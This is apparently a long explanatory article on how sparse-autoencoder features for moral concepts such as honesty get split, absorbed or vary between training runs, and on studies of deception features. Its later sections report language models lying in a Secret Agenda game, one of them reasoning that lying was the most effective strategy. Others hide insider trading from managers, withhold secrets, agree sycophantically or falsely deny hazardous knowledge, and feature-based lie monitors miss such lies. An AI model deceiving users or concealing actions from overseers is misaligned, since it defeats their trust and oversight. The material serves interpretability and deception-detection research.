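Chanin and colleagues prove a more general result by letting absorption vary from δ = 0 (none) to δ = 1 (complete). The general feature's encoder weights are g − δs and the narrower feature's direction is s + δg. On flattery, the general feature fires at 1 − δ and the narrower one at 1. The reconstruction is always perfect, because

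(1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s

Their penalty adds up the activations, which gives 2 − δ. It falls from 2 to 1 as absorption increases, a larger drop than in the table because their proof ignores the growing length of the narrower feature's direction. With the length included, as in the loss that Templeton and colleagues used, the penalty is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This is 2 with no absorption, about 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and about 1.41 with complete absorption. It falls as absorption increases, so the conclusion holds for either penalty.

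The proof compares only dictionaries of this form and does not show that training will find the one with complete absorption. To test whether it does, Chanin and colleagues trained small sparse autoencoders on artificial vectors built from four known directions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one direction occurred only together with a more general one, the autoencoder absorbed the general direction into the narrower feature, as expected from the proof.

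Some sparse autoencoders limit how many features can be active instead of using a sparsity penalty, but this doesn't remove the problem. One of them also showed absorption on artificial data, since using one feature instead of two leaves room for another to be active.

A narrower moral concept can occur without the general one. Compliments, for example, are sometimes dishonest and sometimes sincere. In an artificial experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the narrower direction occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time. When both were present, the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1, which they call partial absorption. Weak activations of a dishonesty feature might therefore be partly absorbed cases of real dishonesty, and a labeller who rounds them to zero would record the feature as inactive in those cases.

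None of these experiments involved moral features, so the rate of absorption among moral features is unknown. Absorption only requires that a narrower concept usually occurs with a more general one, which seems likely for flattery and dishonesty or for confession and honesty. It could also explain why a feature labelled "deception" fails to activate while a model lies.

Absorption is hard to see in a list of top-activating examples. The dishonesty feature's list might contain forgeries, false alibis and rigged scales, but it wouldn't show that the feature fails to activate on flattery. "Dishonesty other than flattery" would be a more accurate label. The flattery feature's label would also be incomplete, because that feature's direction now includes general dishonesty, and steering with that direction would change both.

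### Whether there is a right set of features

If splitting and absorption depend on a dictionary's size, some size might divide the model's concepts correctly. Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that an unlimited dictionary would find an idealised set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries only summarise. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether features could form a canonical set, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible units.

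"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by moving features between GPT-2 Small dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and between two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. If adding a feature from a larger dictionary improved the smaller one's reconstruction, the feature contained information the smaller one lacked. A feature that made the reconstruction worse duplicated something already there. Features whose directions differed from everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve it. In the GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

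To find out whether features divide further, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It used about four of its 2,304 units to describe each of 49,152 GPT-2 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's units and asked to pick the feature's description from five options, it chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing.

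The sparsity penalty can also combine unrelated concepts into single features. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so two fire for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination, so only one has to fire. A moral dictionary could similarly have a feature for "confession to a priest" and another for "confession to the police" but none for confession in general.

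This is good evidence against treating any one dictionary as the model's list of concepts. It is weaker evidence that no such list exists, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether it does. They studied only two language models and no dictionary as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet, and their second autoencoder accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A broad moral label may therefore be right at one size and a narrow one at another.

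### Different random seeds

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ because training starts from random weights, which a number called the seed determines. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. Dictionaries with the older sparsity penalty were more consistent than those that limit the number of active features, even at the same sparsity.

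An earlier result looks more encouraging. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two small models trained with different seeds. They matched each feature in one dictionary to the feature in the other with the most similar activations on the same text, and the median correlation was 0.72. The two figures measure different things, because a correlation of 0.72 may still be too low for two features to count as the same. They suggest that some of the poorer matches may come from dictionaries splitting the same concept in different ways.

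*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated, for each feature, the probability that a similar one would turn up in an independently trained dictionary. Stable features, those likely to reappear, carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little individual effect, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text. A moral feature that appears under only one seed is therefore more likely than a stable one to detect an unusual word or phrase.

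But unstable features are not merely noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that groups of them could cover the same small region of the model's vector space under different seeds, even when no individual feature matched. A two-dimensional example shows how. One dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). For the vector (1, 2), the first dictionary's activations are 1 and 2, and the second's are 2 and 1:

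2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2)

Both reconstructions are perfect and both penalties are 3, so the dictionaries have the same loss on this vector and we can't use it to choose between them. Suppose the first dictionary's features fit the labels "admitting a fault" and "accuracy". Each of the second dictionary's features would then respond to a mixture of the two and might need a different name. Both pairs of features span the same plane, so a name for the pair would be more reliable than a name for either feature.

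However, a feature's stability does not show that it has a moral meaning. A feature for the word "honest" could reappear under every seed because the word is common and easy to detect.

### Nested dictionaries as a remedy

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries inside one another. Bussmann and colleagues used one with 65,536 features for Gemma-2-2B. The first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the model's vectors by themselves, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally the full set. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, the main part of the loss is

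L = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

The smaller sets push the dictionary toward general features, because a few thousand features cannot cover every special case. Absorption also increases the smaller sets' reconstruction error. Suppose the dishonesty feature is in the first set and the flattery feature is in a later one. If the dishonesty feature does not fire on flattery, the first set reconstructs nothing of g + s, and its squared error is 2. If it fires at 1, the error is 1. With a sparsity penalty, absorption reduced the loss by 0.59λ, or about 0.29 at λ = 0.5. That is less than the extra error of 1, so training should keep the dishonesty feature active, at least if the loss counts the penalty only once.

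With an average of 40 active features per token, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the spelling task, compared with 0.49 for the standard design. It needed one feature per first letter on average, while the standard design needed three.

A small model trained on children's stories gives an example closer to ordinary meaning. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a standard dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not fire on "Lily", which had its own feature. A nested dictionary of 25,000 features kept the broad feature intact and also had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue".

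The nested dictionary's drawbacks were modest. It explained 70 percent of the variance in Gemma's activity, compared with 72 percent for the standard one, and took about 50 percent longer to train. Automatic label scores were about the same for both, which further suggests that those scores do not detect absorption well.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also finds that nesting substantially reduces absorption and splitting, but that it "does not fully resolve" them. *HiPACE* (2026) examines the mathematical argument that the first feature in a nested dictionary will align with the general concept. The argument needs an extra assumption about the data or the training, because the average vector also contains the specific concepts, so the first feature could end up as a mixture. Nesting also helps less when the general and narrower features are in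 the same set, since they then reconstruct the vectors together at every stage. Nested training is a sensible choice for finding broad moral features, but its low absorption rate was measured on a spelling task and may not carry over to honesty or guilt.

### Comparing the divisions with human moral categories

Even a dictionary without splitting or absorption might not divide morality as people do. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared language models with Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that bases moral judgement on a few innate concerns. The study used six: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, each paired with its violation, such as care with harm.

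The study used linear probes rather than sparse autoencoders, so it describes information in the models' vectors, not the features of any dictionary. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson had 40 pairs of sentences, one with moral content and the other neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. He trained a probe on 32 of the pairs to tell the two kinds apart and used its weights as the foundation's direction. He used three open models from the research institute Ai2, with about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, none of which had been trained as chatbots.

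The cosine similarities between the six directions would be close to 1 if the models had only a general detector for moral content, and close to 0 if they represented the foundations as unrelated. The average over all pairs was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the moral directions share something that the other concepts do not. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, this might be emotional weight rather than morality.

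In the simplest case, each foundation's direction has length 1 and is the sum of a part common to all the foundations and a part of its own, with all these parts at right angles. The cosine similarity between two directions is then the squared length of the common part, so the common part has length √0.26 = 0.51 and the foundation's own part has length √0.74 = 0.86. If the models' activity had this structure, which the study did not test, the penalty on a passage about one foundation would be 0.51 + 0.86 = 1.37 for a dictionary with separate features for the two parts, and 1 for a dictionary that merged them. A standard sparse autoencoder might therefore learn features for care or loyalty without learning one for morality in general.

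Moral Foundations Theory distinguishes concerns that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) from those that hold groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). The directions in the models did not divide this way. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different groups in the theory. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the arrangement reflects statistical patterns in the training text.

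The evidence against the theory's grouping is weak. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Each probe also had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences, which can make its direction imprecise even when its answers are accurate. The result still gives labellers a reason not to assume that models divide morality as people do, though it does not show that they divide it differently. Someone who knows the theory might see a feature that fires on both cruelty and defilement as a mixture of two concepts, although the model may represent them as closely related.

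The study also trained probes on dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The direction for each dilemma overlapped with the directions of its two foundations 2.7 times as much as with those of a mismatched pair, but most of the direction lay outside both. A feature that fires on such cases may therefore need a name for the conflict itself, because "care" or "authority" would describe only part of it.

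### Checking neighbours, sizes and seeds

A labeller can start by listing the features with the highest cosine similarity to the candidate, which will often include the other products of a split. This list could easily miss a feature involved in absorption. The "short" feature, for example, had a similarity of only 0.12 to the first-letter probe. To find absorption, it is better to collect passages where the moral concept is present but the candidate does not fire, and list the features that do.

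The two-by-two test for "honesty" provides such passages. Feature R in that invented example fired on only 4 of the 40 passages that described honest conduct without moral words. Suppose a feature labelled "disclosing a fault" fires on 30 of the other 36, but on only 2 of the 80 passages without honest conduct. Together the two features cover 34 of the 40, so "honesty" fits the pair much better than R alone. The count on the 80 passages is essential because any frequently active feature would increase the coverage.

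Chanin and colleagues use a more systematic version of this check to detect splitting. They train a classifier on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. One dictionary, for example, split words beginning with L between two features, one that fired on the capital letter and one that fired on the lower-case letter.

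The labeller should then run the same passages through a smaller and a larger dictionary for the same layer, and through at least one dictionary trained with another seed. Within one language model, cosine similarity between feature directions can identify possible matches, but no cut-off suits every case. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. Comparing activations on the same passages provides a second check, which also works between different language models, whose directions are not directly comparable.

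| What the labeller finds | What to do with the name "honesty" |
|---|---|
| Another feature fires on the honest passages that the candidate misses | Give the candidate a narrower name, or apply "honesty" to the group |
| A smaller dictionary has one feature that covers the whole group | Use "honesty" for that feature and state the dictionary's size |
| A larger dictionary divides the candidate into several features | Keep the broad name only if the candidate fires across all of their cases |
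| No similar feature or group appears under another seed | Look for a rare word or phrase that explains the activations, and present the name as provisional |
| Other seeds divide the same group of passages differently | Name the group and describe its members by their passages |

Public dictionaries often come in several sizes, so the size check may take little work. Checking a second seed may require training a new dictionary, which outsiders cannot do for a model whose internal activity is private. In that case, the label should include a note that it is based on a single training run.

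## Checking the label against what the model itself does

A feature could respond to honest conduct in any wording, with no gaps from splitting or absorption, and still be unrelated to the model's own honesty. The two-by-two test didn't check for this, because every passage in it was about Ada and her car. To support the behaviour claim, a labeller has to observe the feature while the model is answering honestly or dishonestly. Researchers have done this mostly with lying.

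### Portrayed and performed conduct

A model can process a lie in three quite different situations.

| Situation | Example | Who is being dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Text about lying | "Perjury carries a prison sentence." | Nobody |
| A lie told by a character or a user | "I never saw the money," said the clerk, with the notes in his coat. | Someone other than the model |
| A lie told by the model | An AI agent imports eight files and tells its user that it imported ten. | The model |

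The first two are portrayed conduct, meaning that the text discusses the conduct or shows someone other than the model engaging in it. The third is performed conduct, because the model's own answer misleads the reader.

A sparse autoencoder trained on web text learns almost entirely from portrayals of conduct, such as novels, court reports and forum posts. These usually make a lie visible, for example when a narrator reveals the truth or another character objects, and a feature can rely on those signs. When a model lies to a user, no narrator points out the lie. The sentence "I imported ten files" reads the same whether it is true or false, and only the record of the import shows the difference. A feature that responds to accusations and exposed liars could therefore have an excellent label score and stay inactive while the model lies.

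To predict a lying character's next line, a model has to work out what a liar would say, and it may use some of the same features when it lies itself. Only an experiment can show whether a particular feature is used in both cases.

Such an experiment needs a rule for deciding when the model has deceived someone. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test for AI agents that use software tools, counts a statement as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the task, the agent's actions or their outcome. Statements are judged against the record of what the agent did. Honest uncertainty, open refusal and ordinary failure don't count. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) also excludes answers that quote, explain or reject a deceptive plan, and openly harmful answers that mislead nobody. A "deception" feature might fire strongly on many of these excluded answers because deception is their subject.

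The definition in *AgentDecept* does not depend on intent, so it suits the behaviour claim. The rules in *Confidently Deceptive* partly depend on intent, because they exclude mistakes that show no sign of intent to mislead. The motive claim requires more than a misleading statement. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the standard philosophical definition of deception, which is intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) separates conditioned deception, such as an opossum playing dead, from tactical deception, which would change if the deceiver had different beliefs about its target. When a person instructs a model to mislead, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) attributes the deceptive aim to that person, unless the model selects the misleading answer for its expected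 effect.

### A game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, put language models in a position where lying was the easiest way to win. They adapted the board game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden minority tries to get its leader elected. The researchers wrote a history of five rounds and had the model take over in the sixth as the Fascist Leader, who was running for president and would win the game at once if elected. Other players demanded to know whether the candidate was Liberal or Fascist. The model was told that the rules forbade lying in speeches but that nobody enforced this. It then wrote a speech in which it either admitted to being Fascist or falsely claimed to be Liberal.

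All 38 models that the researchers tested, from most of the large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, lied at least once. In a version about snails and slugs, without the political terms, all six models tested lied. But Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet openly admitted its side in a version with teams called Truthers and Liars.

Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, too few to compare most models. A model that lied in both of its trials could have a true lying rate as low as 16 percent (the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval), while for a model that lied in all 30 the lower end is 88 percent. The prompt also begins by telling the model to play "ruthlessly to win". DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that their results therefore can't show that models lie spontaneously.

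The instruction also puts these lies somewhere between portrayed and performed conduct, since the model writes the speech itself but for a character it has been told to play. Nobody told it to lie, though. In its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro considered whether anyone could check its claim and concluded that calling itself Liberal was the most effective strategy. That is some evidence that it chose the lie for its effect, but the researchers examined the features of other models, not Gemini 2.5 Pro.

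### Deception labels that stayed inactive

To study features, DeLeeuw and colleagues used Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for that model. They searched for features whose automatic labels contained words such as "deception", "manipulation" and "falsehood", then checked which of those features fired when Gemma lied in the game.

| Feature | Automatic label | During the lies |
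|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Inactive in most examples |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Inactive in most examples |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Inactive in most examples |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Inactive in most examples |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |

The same four features were also inactive on selected examples from an earlier experiment, in which an AI stock trader hid its use of inside information from its managers.

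This is what we would expect if the four features track portrayed deception. Two of the labels name the kind of text involved, political speech and news. But the features may also not have activated because their labels were wrong from the start, or because narrower features absorbed these cases. Whatever the reason, a monitor that watched only those four features would have missed most of these lies, which counts against using the labels to monitor for them.

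The activity of the secrecy feature is harder to interpret. Both the name of the game, Secret Agenda, and its rules about secret loyalties and hidden roles mention secrecy, so feature 5665 might fire just as strongly when the player tells the truth. DeLeeuw and colleagues report no comparison between truthful and deceptive play, and they recommend more control conditions for future work.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) provides a set of statements that separates the speaker's role from the truth of the statement. They come from Among Us, a game in which Impostors try to pass as Crewmates. The set includes 1,616 false statements by Crewmates and 1,616 statements by Impostors that contain no falsehood. A feature that fires on the second group and not the first tracks the deceptive role, and the reverse pattern would suggest that it tracks falsehood. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers had to instruct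 the models to produce all of the Crewmates' false statements. They also instructed the models to produce 1,303 of the Impostors' statements. A feature could therefore respond to the instruction rather than to the role or the falsehood.

A yes-or-no test also misses much of what deceptive players do. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us between AI agents and found that they deceived mainly by equivocating and seldom told outright lies. A feature might fire when a model gives an evasive answer but not when it falsely claims "I am a Liberal", or the reverse.

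### Suppressing more than 100 features

DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried to stop the lying by steering. They used Llama 3.3 70B, with a dictionary and online controls from the company Goodfire. The controls run from −1, which suppresses a feature as far as possible, to +1, which maximises it. In the snails-and-slugs version, they adjusted more than 100 hand-picked features with labels about deception, lying, scheming, concealment, identity and reporting.

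Llama kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. Suppressing individual features labelled for deception never made it answer honestly. It lied whether the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. When the researchers suppressed "Bananas and banana-related concepts" for comparison, the model stopped mentioning bananas, so suppression worked for at least one kind of feature.

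The banana test is a useful check on the suppression method, but it is an easier task because suppressing a topic only requires keeping certain words out of the answer. The sentence "I am a Snail" contains no word about deception to remove. A fairer comparison would be to ask Llama for an essay on fraud and see whether suppressing the deception features changes the essay's subject. If it did, the labels would be right about deception portrayed in text and wrong only as descriptions of the model's own conduct.

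An appendix to the study lists three exceptions to the negative result:

1. Suppressing three features together as far as possible occasionally prevented the lie, but made the text much less coherent.
2. Maximising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty-sounding admissions that resembled public apologies.
3. Maximising "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth.

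The second exception came from a feature whose label describes grammar, though someone who knew only its effect might have named it "guilt" or "confession". The third came from a feature whose label is about the victims of deception but which could make the model deceive, so a feature for behavior described in text may sometimes affect the model's own behavior too. The researchers give no success rates for these cases, so they are only leads to follow up.

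DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They had no paid computing resources, chose the features by hand, and do not report how many times they tested each one. Steering sometimes changed the form of the lie, and they suggest that the features may influence how the model expresses deception rather than whether it deceives. The experiment gives fair evidence that none of these features alone switches lying on or off in this game. Larger groups of features might still do so, since a dictionary may have divided deception among many of them.

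### Features that separated insider trades from refusals

The study's other experiment used no deception labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues wrote 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information and sorted the answers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into three groups. In "engagement", the model made the trade. In "helpful", it identified the trade without making it. Every other answer counted as "refusal", which was the largest group. The researchers then ranked features by

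| mean activation on engagement − mean activation on refusal |

where the outer bars mean that the sign is ignored. Plots of the features' combined activity showed the two groups in separate clusters, and the researchers concluded that the dictionary captures "meaningful ethical decision-making patterns". The labels of the top four features suggest something simpler. Two are about trading, one covering financial transactions and the other computer code that carries out trades. A third is about the regulation of securities markets, and the fourth is about fields for quantities in structured data.

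An answer that makes a trade must specify what to buy and how much. Features for quantities and trading code would therefore separate such answers from refusals even if the trade were legal. The regulation feature may be closer to the ethical question, but it could equally activate on a refusal that mentions the law. The researchers could have tested the ethical reading by adding prompts that offer a lawful trade. If the same features separated lawful trades from refusals to trade, they would be features for trading.

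The ranking formula also favours features with large activations. Suppose a formatting feature averages 10 on engagement and 8 on refusal, while a feature for wrongdoing averages 1 and 0. The formatting feature ranks higher because its averages differ by 2 rather than 1, even if its activations vary so much that the two groups overlap. The four labels also come from a dictionary for a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama, although the larger model gave the answers. Since the smaller model did not make the decision, its features are more likely to reflect the text than the larger model's ethics.

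Making the trade is also not deception in itself. *Confidently Deceptive* does not count an openly unethical act as deception if it misleads nobody. The two parts of the study therefore measured different conduct, so the experiment does not support the idea that unlabelled features detect lies where labelled ones fail.

### Steering that did change the answer

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, July 2026) seems to contradict the steering result. The researchers steered features in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and made it reveal a secret word on every prompt where it had been withholding one. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder learns to predict the output of one of the model's components from that component's input, rather than rebuilding a vector as a sparse autoencoder does. Transcoders make it easier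 to trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones.

Each of the 100 prompts gave the model a secret word, said in some form that it must stay hidden, and then had the user ask for it. Lim and colleagues classed an answer as deceptive if it did not reveal the word. They looked for features connected to words such as "private", "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompt, followed the connections towards the output, and steered the features they found. They kept each feature that flipped an answer when steered, which gave them 112 "deception features".

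If a feature's activation is x, positive steering changes it to x + 5x and negative steering to x − 5x. A feature at 2 goes to 12 or −8. Negative steering pushes the model in the opposite direction instead of only switching the feature off.

Lim and colleagues tested the ten features that were active on the most prompts, then the two of those with the most connections to the rest of the ten. Those two had the labels "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality".

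| Features steered | Direction | Change in answers | Average for control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | Negative | 100% of withheld words revealed | – |
| Top ten | Positive | 21% of revealed words withheld | – |
| Top ten | Positive | 50% of withheld words revealed | – |
| Top two | Negative | 100% of withheld words revealed | 45.8% |
| Top two | Positive | 17.3% of revealed words withheld | 3.7% |

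The controls for the top two features were the 28 possible pairs of the remaining eight. The effect of negative steering is large and clearly exceeds the control average. The third row is a problem for the label, though. If the ten features simply increased secrecy, amplifying them should not have made the model reveal half the words it had been keeping secret. Perhaps strong steering in either direction disrupts the model's use of the instruction, in which case disruption may also account for some of the effect of negative steering.

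The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Lim and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 from comparing the chosen features with control groups. Under the formula that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, 28 control pairs cannot give a p-value below 1/29, or about 0.034, and the 100 control groups used for the top ten cannot give one below 1/101, or about 0.01. The researchers also ran the final tests on the same prompts that had shown which features were active most often. All the controls came from the list of 112, so the comparison shows that some features on the list have stronger effects than others but leaves open how features with unrelated labels would have performed.

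Few labels on the list are about deception, and only two include the word "deception". Twenty-nine are just "secret", and most of the others concern hiding, privacy, disclosure or negation. Some features appear more than once, so the 112 entries describe 108 features. For example, feature 95840 in layer 8 is listed as "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality".

"Secrecy features" would be a better name for the group. A model that answers "I can't share that word" has kept a secret without lying, and *AgentDecept* would class that as an open refusal. Lim and colleagues define deception as intentionally withholding available information because of a user's explicit instructions, so a model that politely keeps a password confidential would count as deceiving the person who asks for it.

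The two steering studies therefore do not conflict, because they changed different behaviours in different ways.

| | DeLeeuw and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-4B |
| What counts as deceptive | Falsely claiming to be on the other side | Not revealing a word that the prompt says to hide |
| How they chose the features | By label | By connection to words about secrecy, then by whether steering flipped an answer |
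| Features steered together in the main tests | Usually one | Two or ten |
| Outcome | The lie continued | The model revealed the word |

The findings overlap on secrecy. The only feature that fired reliably when Gemma lied was labelled for secrecy, and secrecy features changed Qwen's answers. Both results could come from features that represent the instruction or situation in the prompt ("this must stay hidden") and have no special connection to lying. Steering Lim and colleagues' group of features while Qwen plays Secret Agenda would test this directly. If Qwen kept lying, the features would be about keeping secrets rather than lying.

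### Features shared by sycophancy and lying

A single name such as "dishonesty" might seem justified if a model uses the same features when it agrees with a user's mistake and when it lies. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked in twelve open models for components that both behaviors share. Pandey mostly studied attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, but also compared sparse autoencoder features in four of the models.

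To study sycophancy, Pandey compared prompts in which a user proposes a wrong answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" with prompts in which the proposed answer is right. To study lying, Pandey compared false and true statements that the model had to judge. In Llama 3.1 8B, with a dictionary of 65,536 features, Pandey took the 100 features that differed most in each comparison, and 41 features were on both lists.

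If each list were a random sample, any feature on the first would have a 100 in 65,536 chance of being on the second. The expected overlap is

100 × 100 / 65,536 ≈ 0.15

so 41 is about 269 times what chance would produce. That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because the lists are not random samples from the whole dictionary. Most features never fire on short trivia questions. If only 2,000 of them did, the expected overlap would be 5, and 41 would be about eight times chance.

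Pandey's third task, a sentiment control, gives a more realistic baseline. The model had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, which involves no lying and no user to please.

| Pair of tasks | Shared features in the top 100 | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and lying | 41 | 269 |
| Lying and sentiment | 32 | 210 |
| Sycophancy and sentiment | 24 | 157 |

Lying shares 32 features with judging film reviews, so an overlap of 41 is only 1.3 times that baseline, or 1.7 times the lower one. Much of the overlap probably comes from features the model uses to evaluate statements in general. Pandey accepts this and calls the shared set "evaluation-general", with an emphasis on factual correctness.

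The sentiment control does not explain the whole overlap between sycophancy and lying. Only 24 sycophancy features are on the sentiment list, so at least 17 of the 41 features that sycophancy shares with lying are not on it. Pandey reports that the difference between 41 and 24 is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but gives no test of 41 against 32, which is the closer comparison.

Those 17 or more features still don't need a moral name. Both contrasts compare a false claim with a true one, and Pandey measured the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it had answered. A feature that represents "this claim is wrong" would appear on both lists whether the model went on to correct the user, agree politely or lie. Pandey says that "lying" here means a signal that separates true from false assertions, with no claim about intent. A reader who saw only the phrase "sycophancy–lying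 features" would expect something much closer to misconduct.

The results for attention heads show how misleading such a name could be. When Pandey silenced the heads shared by the two tasks in Gemma-2-2B, the rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy in judging facts hardly changed (69 and 70 percent). The "sycophancy" heads in that model had been reducing agreement with the user's mistake. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads had the opposite effect, lowering agreement by 61 percentage points from 100 percent. Finding a component with sycophancy prompts therefore does not show whether it makes the model more or less sycophantic. The same applies to features, and Pandey did not steer the 41 shared ones.

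### Detecting lies with many features at once

Even if no single feature tracks a model's lies, a combination of features might. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared sparse features with the model's ordinary vectors ("dense activity"). They trained classifiers on 1,000 synthetic examples that included fabrication, exaggeration and omission, then tested them on four sets of answers from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open models. Both kinds of classifier used the same layer of Gemma-2-27B, and the dictionary had 131,072 features.

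The results below are for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of activations to estimate how likely an answer is to be deceptive. The score is AUROC, here the chance that the classifier ranks a random lie above a random honest answer (0.5 for guessing).

| What the model lies about | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is, for example, a human or an AI | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it has learned to keep secret | 0.51 | 0.46 |
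| The answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 |

In this setting, sparse features detected the lies about as well as the model's dense activity did, and on three of the four sets neither did better than guessing. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the small differences between the columns mean little.

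When the researchers trained a classifier on half of each test set, using the model's activity after a follow-up question about whether it had just been deceptive, scores on the other half rose to between 0.61 and 0.92. The earlier low scores therefore do not mean that the information was missing. Sparse and dense versions were again almost equal. The earlier classifiers had learned to recognise the synthetic lies, but this did not carry over to most of the lies that models had actually told.

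On the last kind of lie, in which a model falsely denies hazardous knowledge, the classifiers tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The effect was stronger in another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, where logistic regression on dense activity scored 0.13 at the deeper of two layers, meaning it ranked the two in the wrong order about 87 percent of the time. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a safety-driven denial in the opposite way from a direct fabrication. A simpler possibility is that the classifier learned the style of the synthetic lies, which differs from the cautious, modest tone of these denials. The researchers also think that the difference between the training and test material probably contributes.

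In Mistral, the best kind of lie to train on (fabrication, exaggeration or omission) also depended on the test set and the layer, and training on all three together never gave the best result. A feature or classifier that detects fabricated facts may therefore miss omissions, so "fabricated facts" is a safer label for it than "deception".

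## Steering the feature and reading the result

A feature that fires whenever a model lies may help cause the lies or may only accompany them. Researchers test this by comparing the model's output with and without steering the feature. Steering gives the most direct evidence for a claim about behaviour, but its results are easy to misread. The output may change because the steering was strong enough to garble the text, or because the feature affects something its label doesn't mention.

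### How steering changes the vector

A common method adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's vector x:

x′ = x + c · dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖

Here c is the steering coefficient. Dividing by ‖dᵢ‖ means that the same coefficient gives a push of the same length for every feature. A related method, clamping, holds the feature's activation at a chosen value v. If the direction has length 1, this amounts to adding (v − fᵢ(x))dᵢ, so the size of the push varies from token to token.

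The three-feature dictionary from the first section shows why suppression can be hard to interpret. On x = (2, 0.5), only feature 1 is active, at 2. Steering it with c = −2 gives x′ = (0, 0.5), which makes feature 1 inactive but activates feature 2 at 0.4. With c = −4, x′ is (−2, 0.5), and features 2 and 3 activate at 1.6 and 0.8. If the model's output then changed, the cause could be the loss of feature 1 or the two newly active features.

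Researchers also have to choose which layer to steer and which tokens to change. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steer one layer per model and change every token of the prompt and the answer. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, try every layer, keep the one with the strongest effect, and change only the last token of the prompt. The first method can change a whole written answer, while the second measures only the model's immediate response to a question.

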